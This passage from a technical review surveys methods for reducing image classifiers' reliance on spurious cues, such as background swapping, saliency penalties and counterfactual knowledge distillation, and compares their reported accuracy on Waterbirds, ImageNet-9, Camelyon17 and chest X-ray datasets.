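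Cutting a dog out along its exact outline leaves its shape visible, so the label "not dog" would teach the network to ignore that shape. Chang and colleagues therefore removed whole rectangles on ImageNet-9, although they used the exact outline when keeping the object. But if grey boxes appear only in images labelled "not $y$", the network can use them to detect the edit, as with the blur in the previous section.

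Inpainting leaves fewer traces, but Xiao and colleagues avoided it when building ImageNet-9 because an inpainting network might have learned to complete a flower by adding an insect. An image labelled "not insect" would then contain an insect.

As a rival method, Chang and his co-authors trained networks with a saliency penalty, which needs the outlines but no edited images. It adds this term to the ordinary loss:

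$$L_{\text{sal}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-r_j)\left(\partial s_y / \partial x_j\right)^2}{\sum_j (1-r_j)},$$

where $s_y$ is the network's score for the correct class, $x_j$ is pixel $j$, and $r_j$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The fraction is the average squared gradient over the background, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty acts directly on the explanation, since it makes the input gradient small wherever people think the network should not look.

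### Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds

All networks were variants of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and each result is an average over three training runs. On ImageNet-9, the network without augmentation scored 82.0% on original photographs and 47.5% on Mixed-Next. Inpainting over the object raised the Mixed-Next score to 50.0%, shuffling the background raised it to 53.3%, and combining both with a saliency penalty raised it to 55.5%.

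Shuffling also raised accuracy on the original photographs, to 83.5%. If the network had only stopped using the background, its accuracy on these photographs should have fallen, because backgrounds help identify objects in ordinary photographs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra pictures of objects helped the network learn the objects better. Higher accuracy on Mixed-Next is therefore not a pure measure of reduced reliance on backgrounds.

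The background gap, computed from their accuracy table, is 19.5 points without augmentation, 16.7 with shuffled backgrounds, 15.4 with inpainted objects and 13.3 with both edits. The network trained with tiled holes had the smallest gap, 12.3 points, but was also the least accurate on all three mixed test sets. Its gap shrank because its accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 71.0% to 58.8%, so the smaller gap is not an improvement.

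On Waterbirds, inpainting over the bird raised accuracy on flipped backgrounds from 76.1% to 85.6% and lowered it on usual backgrounds from 98.4% to 95.2%. The linear model predicts this trade-off when a classifier stops using a useful signal. Adding copies with noise in the background brought flipped accuracy to 89.6%, and the saliency penalty brought it to 90.6%. Filling the hole with noise or shuffled pixels instead of inpainting it gave 73.2% and 71.7%, worse than no augmentation. Grey and tiled fills gave about 82%, but results varied widely between runs.

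Most edits barely helped on camera-trap images. At new locations, AUC was 70.2% without augmentation, 68.9% to 70.8% with edits that removed the animal, and 70.8% to 71.9% with edits that changed the background. These differences were often no larger than those between repeated runs of the same method. The saliency penalty alone reached 72.2%, and the best combination, tiled holes with the penalty, reached 74.0%. Chang and his co-authors note that they had not adapted the inpainting network to camera-trap images. The edits may also have worked as intended on backgrounds without addressing other differences between locations.

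### Three measures compared

Chang and colleagues measured the network's reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet-9 by comparing its predictions for the same objects in the original photographs and in Mixed-Next. Moving a dog onto a bird's background should raise the probability of "bird" only if the network uses the background. For the network trained without augmentation, the probability of the background's class rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points.

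To measure mask overlap, they computed attribution maps with a version of Deep SHAP, the approximation to Shapley scores described earlier, and ranked the pixels by the size of their scores. The overlap is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every object pixel ranks above every background pixel. A random ranking gives an overlap of about the fraction of the image that the object covers. Overlap was therefore below 10% on camera traps, where the animals are often small, and the figures are comparable only within a dataset.

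| Training on ImageNet-9 | Accuracy, Mixed-Next | Pull of the new background (points) | Mask overlap, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 47.5% | 10.1 | 56.7% |
| Object inpainted | 50.0% | 7.4 | 57.5% |
| Background shuffled | 53.3% | 9.2 | 59.8% |
| Both edits and penalty | 55.5% | 6.8 | 60.8% |
| Strong saliency penalty only | 45.9% | not reported | 60.5% |

Inpainting reduced the background's influence by about a quarter, but overlap rose by only 0.8 points, within the variation between runs. Shuffling reduced the influence by less than a tenth and raised overlap by 3.1 points. Someone choosing between these two networks by the overlap of their maps would therefore pick the one that relies more on the background.

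The maps for the shuffled-background network could still be faithful. If a network learns to use the dog more and uses the lawn about as much as before, the dog's share of the map should grow. The higher accuracy on ordinary photographs is consistent with this. The inpainting result is harder to reconcile with faithful maps, because the background's influence fell but the maps barely changed. This may be because the ranking ignores the sign of the scores. Training on empty lawns labelled "not dog" may lead a network to count grass as evidence against a dog, and the grass would then still have a large score in the map.

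The reliance test has two weaknesses. It compares untouched photographs with pasted ones, so the cut edges may cause part of the change. A comparison with Mixed-Same would have controlled for this. The test also resembles the inpainting training, which teaches the network to withhold a label when the usual background appears without the object.

Accuracy and overlap diverge more sharply on Waterbirds. Inpainting raised accuracy on flipped images by 9.5 points, while overlap went from 48.8% to 48.4%. A strong saliency penalty gave the best overlap, 57.7%, but accuracy on flipped images fell to 72.4%, below that of the network without augmentation. The penalized network still scored 97.6% on usual backgrounds, so the accuracy gap between the two halves of the test set grew from 22.3 to 25.2 points. A network that ignored backgrounds should do about equally well on both halves. The penalty moved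 the maps towards the bird, but nothing in the network's accuracy suggested that it relied less on the background.

A network can satisfy a penalty on gradients and still depend on the background, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a network's score has one constant value when less than 40% of the picture is blue and another when more than 60% is blue. For training pictures that are 20% or 80% blue, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, yet swapping the background changes the answer. This can't fully explain the results for Chang's networks, since Deep SHAP compares each image with baseline images and should register such a jump. Nobody covered the marked pixels to check whether those maps were right. Mask overlap can't settle the question because it measures plausibility, and two networks with identical maps get identical scores even if they behave differently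 on a new background.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether overlap predicts accuracy across all the networks they had trained. The squared correlation, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line relationship with overlap accounts for. It was 0.4 on Mixed-Next, 0.08 on flipped Waterbirds and 0.16 at new camera locations. Overlap and accuracy were not positively correlated on original ImageNet-9 photographs. Some of the outliers on Mixed-Next were networks trained with strong saliency penalties. The paper notes that Viviano and colleagues had already reported disappointing gains from this method on medical images.

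### Recombining shape, texture and background

Backgrounds are only one kind of shortcut. A network may also rely on an object's surface texture, which no exchange of backgrounds can separate from its shape. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built an image generator from three parts that can be controlled separately. One produces a mask $m$ for the object's shape, one a texture $f$, and one a background $b$. A fixed formula combines them:

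$$x = m \odot f + (1-m) \odot b.$$

During training, all three parts receive the same class label, and the combined picture has to resemble one from BigGAN, an existing image generator. Further losses keep each part to its own task. They train the shape part to produce a nearly black-and-white mask of reasonable size, the texture part to match patches taken from inside the object, and the background part to produce scenes in which a separate network that detects prominent objects finds none. After training, each part can receive a different label, so the generator can combine a rabbit's shape with a cabbage's texture and a valley background. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations.

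The classifier trained on these pictures has a shared body and three output heads, which predict the classes of the shape, the texture and the background respectively. Whether an edit preserves the label therefore depends on the head. Turning the rabbit's fur into cabbage leaves changes the label for the texture head but not for the shape head.

Sauer and Geiger first tested the idea on handwritten digits whose colours or textures were correlated with the digit in training but random in the test images. In the hardest version, both the digit and its background had wildlife textures. Ordinary training reached 10.1% accuracy, about chance level, and adding recombined images raised this to 85.7%. A control network trained on additional generated images without recombination reached only 10.4%, so the benefit came from breaking the correlation and not from having more images.

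The effects on ImageNet were smaller. On images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, an ordinary network classified by shape 21.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the shape head. Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. On ImageNet-9, the background gap narrowed from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but only 1.2 points of that came from higher accuracy on random backgrounds, and the other 2.8 came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds. The classifier seems to have lost a useful cue without becoming much better at recognising the objects.

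Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to the difference between generated and real images. They also note that their method assumes a clear division between object and background, which many medical images lack. Their results concern the classifier's behaviour, so they are evidence about whether it stopped using a shortcut, not about the quality of its attribution maps.

### Newer networks and generators

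Both studies used convolutional networks and generators that are now several years old. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reran Chang's method with a newer inpainting network. They also made the task harder by removing every training image that breaks the pattern (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). Ordinary training then reached 33.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 79.1% for Chang's method. With the rare images left in, the figures were 74.9% and 85.7%, so edited images helped more when the photographs contained no counterexamples.

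The result carried over less well to a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Without the rare images, Chang's method raised worst-group accuracy from 21.4% to 45.5%. Roder and Schweighofer had not retuned the settings for the transformer, which may explain some of the shortfall. Their own method, which pastes each bird onto a random inpainted background and uses no label-changing edits, reached 92.2% on ResNet-50 and 89.8% on the transformer.

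In Roder and Schweighofer's method, the choice of fill hardly mattered. Inpainting beat simpler fills based on image statistics, such as the average colour, by only about two points in the worst group. This is compatible with the large differences that Chang and his co-authors found, because in their label-changing copies the filled hole is all that remains of the object, and the network has to learn "not waterbird" from it. Roder and Schweighofer's pictures always show a complete bird in front of the background, often hiding part of the fill.

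The mask's outline mattered more. Masks that were too loose did little harm, but overly tight ones sharply lowered accuracy. A tight mask cuts off parts of the bird and can leave them in the background, where they become a misleading clue when another bird is pasted in.

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, found that more realistic backgrounds improved a classifier only when it was also trained to treat images of the same bird alike. They used a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds for every training image. They first trained the network to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds, then trained it to classify with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds reached 92.5%.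 Without the first step, the same generated images gave 89.6%, slightly less than the 91.6% they list for Sagawa's method without generated images.

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) comes close to repeating Chang's comparison on current architectures, since it reports accuracy, background gaps and attribution maps. The method cuts out each object, inpaints the hole, and pastes the object at a random position and size onto a background from any class. Nauen, Moser and colleagues trained ten networks on ImageNet this way, including transformers and ResNets. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points for one mid-sized vision transformer and 0.5 points for ResNet-50, but did not rise for two transformers that already used strong conventional augmentation.

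In a step-by-step comparison on a small transformer, inpainting backgrounds to remove their original objects raised accuracy by 25.7 points over using ordinary photographs. Without inpainting, a dog may be pasted over half a cat, which makes the image a poor example of "dog". Implausible scenes did no harm, and backgrounds from all classes worked better than backgrounds from the object's own class.

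The background gap shrank for all the transformers, mostly because accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose. That is a better way to close it than the one in Sauer and Geiger's results. Nauen and colleagues measured the gap on their own recombined images, which resemble their training data, on ImageNet-9, and on CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. The CounterAnimal figures need some caution. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for the models tested, the gap on this dataset remained even after the background was replaced with grey, so some of the animals in uncommon surroundings must be harder to recognise for other reasons.

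Nauen and his co-authors evaluate the attribution maps by foreground focus, which is the object's share of the total attribution divided by its share of the image area. A bird that fills 20% of the picture and receives 40% of the attribution has a focus of 2, and a uniform map has a focus of 1. Training on recombined images increased the focus of almost all networks under Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and Integrated Gradients. In these networks, the maps and the background gap both improved, unlike in some of Chang's networks.

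Foreground focus compares an attribution map with the object's outline, so like mask overlap it measures plausibility, and it also depends on the attribution method. With Grad-CAM, Swin transformers had a foreground focus below 1, which means the object's share of the attribution was smaller than its share of the image area. These networks classified about 80% of ImageNet images correctly. Nauen and colleagues suspect that the low scores come from how Grad-CAM was implemented for Swin, not from an unusual reliance on backgrounds.

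## Controlled experiments that use a classifier's own counterfactuals

The researchers who swapped backgrounds knew in advance that the background was the shortcut. In many applications, the shortcut is unknown or is a property, such as cell size, that can't be cut out and pasted elsewhere. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier to find the edits. A generator searches for a small, realistic change to a picture that changes the classifier's prediction, and someone who knows the subject decides whether the correct label has changed too. Each edited picture serves as a counterfactual explanation, and then also as a training image if the original label still holds.

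### One round of the method

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, start from a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) One round has four steps:

1. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, the generator changes $x$ as little as possible until the classifier gives a different label $y'$.
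2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If only a shortcut has changed, the edited picture joins the training set under its old label $y$.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the next round starts from the retrained classifier.

In the earlier example of the smile classifier, darkening the watermark leaves the mouth serious, so the teacher labels the edited picture "not smiling" and it is added to the training set. This supplies the kind of example the training set lacks, a serious face with a bold watermark, without anyone having to suspect the watermark beforehand.

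The paper is inconsistent about pictures in which the core feature changed. In its text, the method adds them to the training set under the new label, but in its printed algorithm, it adds only pictures in which a shortcut changed. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, also added them under the new label. Delzer and Bender, who report the same scores for the method, discard pictures in which the core feature changed, as do two later papers from the group.

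The linear model suggests why discarding these counterfactuals does little harm. If a classifier relies on the background, replacing only the duck will not change its answer. So if a generator edits the duck and the answer flips, it has probably changed the lake too. Training on copies in which both features flip leaves the linear model's weights unchanged.

The generator in these experiments is the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). It changes the picture step by step in the direction that raises the probability of the new label, using a diffusion model to keep the picture realistic. Delzer and Bender explain that the direction comes from a smoothed copy of the classifier because the original's gradients can lead to adversarial noise. SCE is also designed to change a single feature at a time. On the next attempt, it blocks whatever it changed before, so a second edit of the same face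 might alter the mouth instead of the watermark.

The teacher can be a person who clicks through pairs of pictures, but in most experiments Bender and colleagues simulate an expert's knowledge with an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. They pointed out in 2023 that anyone who had such data in practice should simply train on it.

### Results on five datasets

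Four of the datasets contain 1,000 images each, with a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label. With two equally common classes, this means that 980 images in each dataset follow the pattern and 20 do not. The fifth dataset, Follicles, consists of 1,507 microscope images from rat ovaries. Follicles are the structures in which egg cells mature, and the task is to distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells, from growing ones, which have more. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so classifying by size alone is correct for 82% of the images.

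| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Best rival | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | smile | opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | hair colour | sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | tumour cells | colouring typical of a hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
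| Follicles | layers of granulosa cells | size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The figures are average group accuracies. The method helped most on Square and Smiling, where the uncorrected classifiers scored about as badly as if they had used only the shortcut. On Blond it raised accuracy by only 6.4 points, possibly because sex is a combination of many visual cues and the uncorrected classifier relied on it less. The gain was also smaller when starting from UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. On Camelyon17, the accuracy of a classifier using UNI's frozen features rose from 70.6% to 75.2%.

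Bender and colleagues gave the rival methods perfect group labels, which mark whether the shortcut is present in each image. They argue that this put their own method at a disadvantage, since it needs no such labels. But their oracle, which judged every generated picture, was trained on unbiased data. Delzer and Bender generated four pictures for each of the 1,000 images, so a human teacher would have had to inspect 4,000 pairs.

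### Where the improvement comes from

Generated images alone do not account for these results. Varying the training images with the same diffusion model, but without using the classifier, raised average group accuracy to 54.9% on Square and 63.1% on Smiling and did not change it on the other three datasets.

The teacher's answers also matter. On a version of Square with a correlation of 0.6, the classifier improved with a human teacher, an oracle, and a simple program that compared the edited area with a mask of the core feature. A teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance performance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from augmentation itself. But the control is harsher than necessary, because a random teacher adds wrongly labelled pictures to the training set, and these would damage a classifier even if correct answers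 contributed little.

Swapping the generator had a large effect. Three other generators, all based on diffusion models, raised accuracy in only four of the nine generator-dataset pairs.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | With SCE | With FastDiME | With DiME | With ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 55.3% |

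One reason the paper gives is that some generators tend to change features that cover few pixels. That would fit ACE's results, which match SCE's where the shortcut is a small watermark but show no gain where it fills the background. Explanations from such a generator may also be misleading, because it can change a small feature that the classifier hardly uses and leave unchanged a large one that the classifier depends on.

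CFKD still worked when every training image followed the spurious pattern, where the rival methods either cannot run or have no examples to learn from. It also improved classifiers when shortcut and label were unrelated. Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher passes on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. This is possible, but an oracle teacher trained on more data could also improve a classifier in ways unrelated to shortcuts.

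### Explanations before and after retraining

Bender and colleagues show counterfactuals for the same images before and after correction. Before correction, the generator flips the classifier's prediction by changing the background of the square, the watermark, the make-up or the size of the follicle. After correction, it changes the square itself, the facial expression, the hair colour or the granulosa cells.

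These are selected examples, but they are stronger evidence than a pair of heat maps. A classifier that ignores mouths will not change its answer when only the mouth changes, so if adding a smile changes the answer, the classifier must respond to smiles to some degree. It may still respond to watermarks as well, and only a reliance test on the watermark could show whether it does.

The pictures also do not show that the explanations became more faithful. As in the linear model, the old and new counterfactuals may be equally accurate about the classifiers that produced them.

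The method also comes with a score, feedback accuracy:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals in which the teacher sees a changed core feature}}{\text{all counterfactuals}},$$

computed on validation images. Its purpose is to choose the best version of the classifier when the validation images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. It seems to do this well. In 2023, Bender and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier on faces whose brightness was perfectly correlated with the label. Over the rounds of correction, feedback accuracy moved with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

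Feedback accuracy measures how plausible explanations are. If a classifier uses only the watermark and its counterfactuals change only the watermark, feedback accuracy is zero even though every explanation is correct. The score also depends on the generator. If a classifier uses both the mouth and the watermark, a generator that tends to edit mouths will produce a high score and hide the classifier's remaining reliance on the watermark. Feedback accuracy is still harder to inflate than mask overlap, provided the edits are clean, because the classifier has to change its prediction.

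### The follicle case

The method grew out of a case in which heat maps had failed. An industrial partner had given Bender and colleagues an accurate YOLO-type follicle detector for toxicity tests. Heat maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation did not show the expected attention to layers of granulosa cells, or reveal what the detector used instead. The researchers then produced counterfactuals, which enlarged or shrank the follicle, suggesting that the detector relied on follicle size.

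They take this as a sign that attribution maps find only some shortcuts, which is to be expected because size has no location. A map that highlights the edge of a follicle is consistent with a network that uses the follicle's diameter and with one that uses its outer cells. Similarly, the watermark is present in every picture at varying strength, so a bright corner in the map does not show whether the mark was faint or bold. Such maps may correctly show which regions the network uses without showing which property of those regions matters.

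However, the comparison is flawed because the heat maps explained the detector, whereas the counterfactuals explained a separate classifier that the researchers had trained on cropped and masked images. The two networks may have used different features. The case shows that counterfactuals can reveal reliance on size and that heat maps of a related network did not, but it does not establish that the maps were unfaithful to the detector.

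After three rounds with a human teacher and 100 counterfactuals per round, the generator's edits were directed at removing granulosa cells instead of shrinking the follicle. The only evidence for this result at the time was example images, because there were no unbiased test images. The accuracies in the table above came two years later. Examples can also be hard to interpret. For a face classifier with a brightness shortcut, the difference between the counterfactuals before and after correction is not obvious, according to the 2023 paper, although accuracy had clearly improved.

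### A comparison with rival methods

Delzer and Bender's 2026 paper, which they call a reproducibility study, is not independent, because Bender developed CFKD and both of them had worked on the 2025 paper. CFKD's scores on the five datasets above are identical to the earlier ones to the decimal, so they add no new evidence in its favour. The study is more informative about the rival methods, new versions of the datasets and the worst groups.

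Two of the competing methods use group labels directly. Group DRO is the reweighting method of Sagawa and colleagues. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with an equal number of images from each group.

The other two belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, and look for the shortcut inside the network. They compare the network's internal activations $a$ for images with and without the shortcut and compute a direction $v$, of length 1, along which the two sets differ. P-ClArC then replaces the part of every activation that lies along this direction:

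$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. To the later layers, every face now seems to have a faint watermark. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda\,(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, which makes the output $f$ less sensitive to movement along $v$. Like the saliency penalty that Chang and colleagues tested, it acts on gradients and so on the effect of tiny changes.

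Delzer and Bender tested all methods on Follicles and on two versions of each of the other datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the pattern. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is present in half of one class and almost absent from the other, which leaves a single rare group. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the second highest in two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, its average group accuracy was 75.4%, the same as the uncorrected model's, while accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR averaged 81.8% there.

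Some of the successes are also weaker in the worst group. On symmetric Smiling, average accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%, but worst-group accuracy after correction was only 51.2%. On symmetric Camelyon17, it was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC. Given such large gaps, these classifiers probably still relied considerably on the shortcut. On symmetric Square, by contrast, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 88.3%.

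The Follicles result looks less impressive here than in the 2025 paper. The uncorrected classifier scores 72.5% instead of 65.9%, and DFR scores 82.7% instead of 73.3%, which puts DFR within 1.2 points of CFKD. The test set has only about 150 images, and a single image from the smallest group can shift the average by roughly 1.2 points.

For every dataset except Follicles, DFR had eight images per group to learn from. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, leaving almost no error to correct. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen before. Delzer and Bender did not do this because they wanted to give every method the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR.

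Choosing among trained versions was harder still. Except on Follicles, the validation set contained two images from each rare group, and the rival methods' settings were tuned on average group accuracy on this set. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC had higher validation accuracy when applied near the input, but a middle layer did better on the test images. CFKD instead used feedback accuracy, as judged by the oracle, so part of its lead may come from better selection rather than better training images.

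### Group labels from heat maps

Group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them from attribution maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a map for every image and clusters the maps by similarity. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a shortcut. If the maps are faithful and specific enough, faces that the network classified by their watermark should fall in the same cluster.

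This worked for Square, where almost all the labels were correct. On Blond it produced no usable labels, because the maps clustered by background colour instead of sex. On symmetric Camelyon17 they clustered by a black bar that appeared in a few images of one class. In one of the rare groups of symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the labels were correct. The network may have used the black bar or the background colour, in which case the maps were accurate, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

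They also noticed that maps that looked convincing to people did not always give good clusters. On the face images, easily readable maps often gave poor clusters, while rather ugly maps of Square separated the groups very well. This observation is informal, but it is a practical example of how a map's plausibility can differ from its usefulness.

### Faster counterfactuals

CFKD was the slowest method in the comparison. SCE produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on one high-end graphics processor, so 4,000 pictures take more than two days. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid the slow search by using a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP, to turn the image into a vector $z$. They then move $z$ along one direction $v_k$ from a prepared dictionary, in which each direction ideally corresponds to a single concept such as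 hair colour. A diffusion model turns the result back into a picture.

To decide how far to move, they approximate the classifier by a linear score $w^\top z$ and reverse its sign:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^\top z' = -w^\top z.$$

The edit needs a single calculation and no gradients. On Square, it produced about 64 counterfactuals per second, roughly 3,200 times as many as SCE. Its average group accuracy was slightly lower than SCE's in the 2025 paper, at 91.9% versus 94.5% on Square and 78.3% versus 79.1% on Blond.

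*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and repeated many of the experiments over several training runs. An edit now moves a component to the end of the range seen in real images, so that it does not overshoot. The paper reports gain, the percentage of the gap between average group accuracy and 100% that the correction closes. For example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% is a gain of 50.

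| Dataset | Gain, new method | Gain, SCE | Counterfactuals per second, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 47.8 |
| Blond | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 23.4 (one run) | 14.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 35.0 ± 10.0 | 22.2 (one run) | 0.35 |

For Square, these runs confirm that correction with SCE does not depend on a lucky start. SCE was run only once on each of the other two datasets because a run takes days. The Camelyon17 figures are not comparable with those in the earlier papers, since every training image here followed the pattern.

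The researchers also plotted the classifier's answers on Square against the brightness of the square and of the background. After correction with the new method, the boundary between the two answers had shifted so that they depended more on the square and less on the background. Because the test varies each feature separately, it measures reliance, and it provides the most direct evidence in this line of work that a classifier stopped depending mainly on its shortcut.

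A fixed dictionary also reduces the teacher's work. All edits along one direction should change the same attribute, so a person can judge each direction once instead of judging every picture. Judging by direction did not reduce the gain on Square, but on Blond the gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 because the directions mixed hair colour with other attributes.

### Checking the explanations themselves

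Bender and colleagues score the counterfactuals for fidelity, their word for faithfulness. One score is the share of edits flipping the classifier's answer that also flip the answer of a separately trained copy. This check is meant to exclude adversarial noise. SCE scored 96.5% on Blond, even though many of its edits added masks and odd textures to the faces. Bender and colleagues explain that a meaningless pattern will pass the check if it fools every classifier trained on the same data.

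Another score, unbiasedness, comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Among images whose background and square indicate different classes, let $\nu$ be the share in which the classifier follows the feature it generally prefers. Let $s$ be the share of edits that change this feature at least as much as the other. The score is the smaller of $s/\nu$ and $\nu/s$. If a classifier follows the background in 90% of the conflicts but 45% of the edits change the background at least as much as the square, the score is 50%. The new method scored 96.5% on Square, 72.3% on Blond and 56.8% on Camelyon17, and SCE scored 81.5%, 77.9% and 76.4%.

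These scores compare the explanation with the classifier's behaviour, not with what people think the classifier should use. The paper reports them only for the biased classifiers, before retraining, so they cannot show whether augmentation made the counterfactuals more or less faithful.

The same paper includes a stricter check for individual directions. An edit counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its prediction for the finished picture and a check with the foundation model confirms that the intended component moved. The paper applied this to a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats that had learned to rely on jets of water. One direction, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", flipped the prediction of the classifier's linear approximation for 309 images, but only 4 of those flips were verified. The direction for water jets had 92 verified flips. After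 correction, the classifier's accuracy on pictures without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

The method found that a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to tell freight cars from passenger cars relied on a view down railway tracks, a shortcut that nobody had planted or previously reported. Correcting it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but one of the test groups had only 28 freight cars, so a single photograph can change the average by nearly that much. Many of the edits also rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding tracks.

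### Training on the wrong labels

The teacher in CFKD mainly keeps wrong labels out of the training set, but Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately train on wrong labels in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*. They edit a picture of a waterbird until a classifier classifies it as "landbird", keep that label, and train a new classifier only on pictures made this way. A person would still see a waterbird, because the edits are so faint that the paper magnifies them 40 times to make them visible. The new classifier is then tested on unedited photographs with correct labels.

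The edited picture $x'$ minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x', y') - \tau\,\hat{q}(x', y') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_0.$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ pushes the classifier's prediction towards the new label $y'$. The $\hat{q}$ term rewards pictures that resemble real examples of the new class, and the last term limits the number of changed pixels. Without the $\hat{q}$ term, the edits are close to ordinary adversarial examples, though networks can also learn to classify normal pictures from those.

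If the new labels are random, neither the visible bird nor the visible background predicts them, so the new network has to learn from the faint edit. This would break the original link between background and label, but the edit could easily carry traces of water or forest, given that the first classifier relied on them. Sadiku and colleagues have no theory yet of why the edit should favour the bird. They also define the new label as different from the old one but then say they chose it at random, and with two classes both cannot be true. If the label always changed, the visible background would still predict it, but in reverse.

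On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training and 56.6% to 63.0% for training on other kinds of perturbation. Overall accuracy was about a point lower than with ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer reached a much higher 92.2% by pasting birds onto random backgrounds, but their method needs outlines of the birds, while this one needs neither outlines nor a teacher.

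Sadiku and colleagues say that saliency maps confirm a shift of attention from the background to the animal, but they print maps for only one bird and one dog. Worst-group accuracy is better evidence that the network relies less on the background, and they report no test of whether the maps accurately reflect that reliance.

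## Chest X-ray experiments that vary the strength of a shortcut

In their follicle and Camelyon17 experiments, Bender and colleagues compared classifiers before and after a correction. Researchers working on chest X-rays have also varied how strongly a shortcut correlates with a disease. Varying the correlation checks the reliance test itself, because a working test should give higher scores to classifiers trained on stronger correlations.

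In one such experiment, the disease is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is the X-ray view. In a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, the beam enters through the patient's back, and the patient usually stands. In an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray, the beam enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. A classifier can use the view to guess whether there is fluid, even though the view does not determine this.

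### Editing the view in three steps

Nobody can cut the view out of an X-ray and paste in another, since it affects the whole picture. The researchers instead used a structural causal model, which lists the variables that matter, says which ones influence which, and gives a function for producing each variable from its causes. For the image, the function is

$$x = f(u;\, v, s, a, e),$$

where $v$ is the view, $s$ the patient's sex, $a$ the age and $e$ the presence of effusion. The noise $u$ stands for everything else about this patient and this exposure, such as the shape of the ribs. A counterfactual image then takes three steps:

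1. Infer the noise $u$ from the real image and its recorded variables.
2. Change the view from $v$ to $v'$ and keep the other variables.
3. Regenerate the image as $x' = f(u;\, v', s, a, e)$.

The result is an estimate of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked if taken from the other side. The edit should preserve the label because the view does not cause fluid, even though illness affects which view is chosen. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) had already applied this kind of model to chest X-rays.

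RadCF, a generator from September 2026, carries out the steps with a method called flow matching. An autoencoder compresses the X-ray, and a second network moves the compressed version towards random noise in 200 small steps, using the recorded variables as input. The end point serves as $u$. Running these 200 steps backwards with the new view gives the edited X-ray. RadCF's developers trained it on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford and then adapted it to 100,000 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

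### Ten levels of correlation

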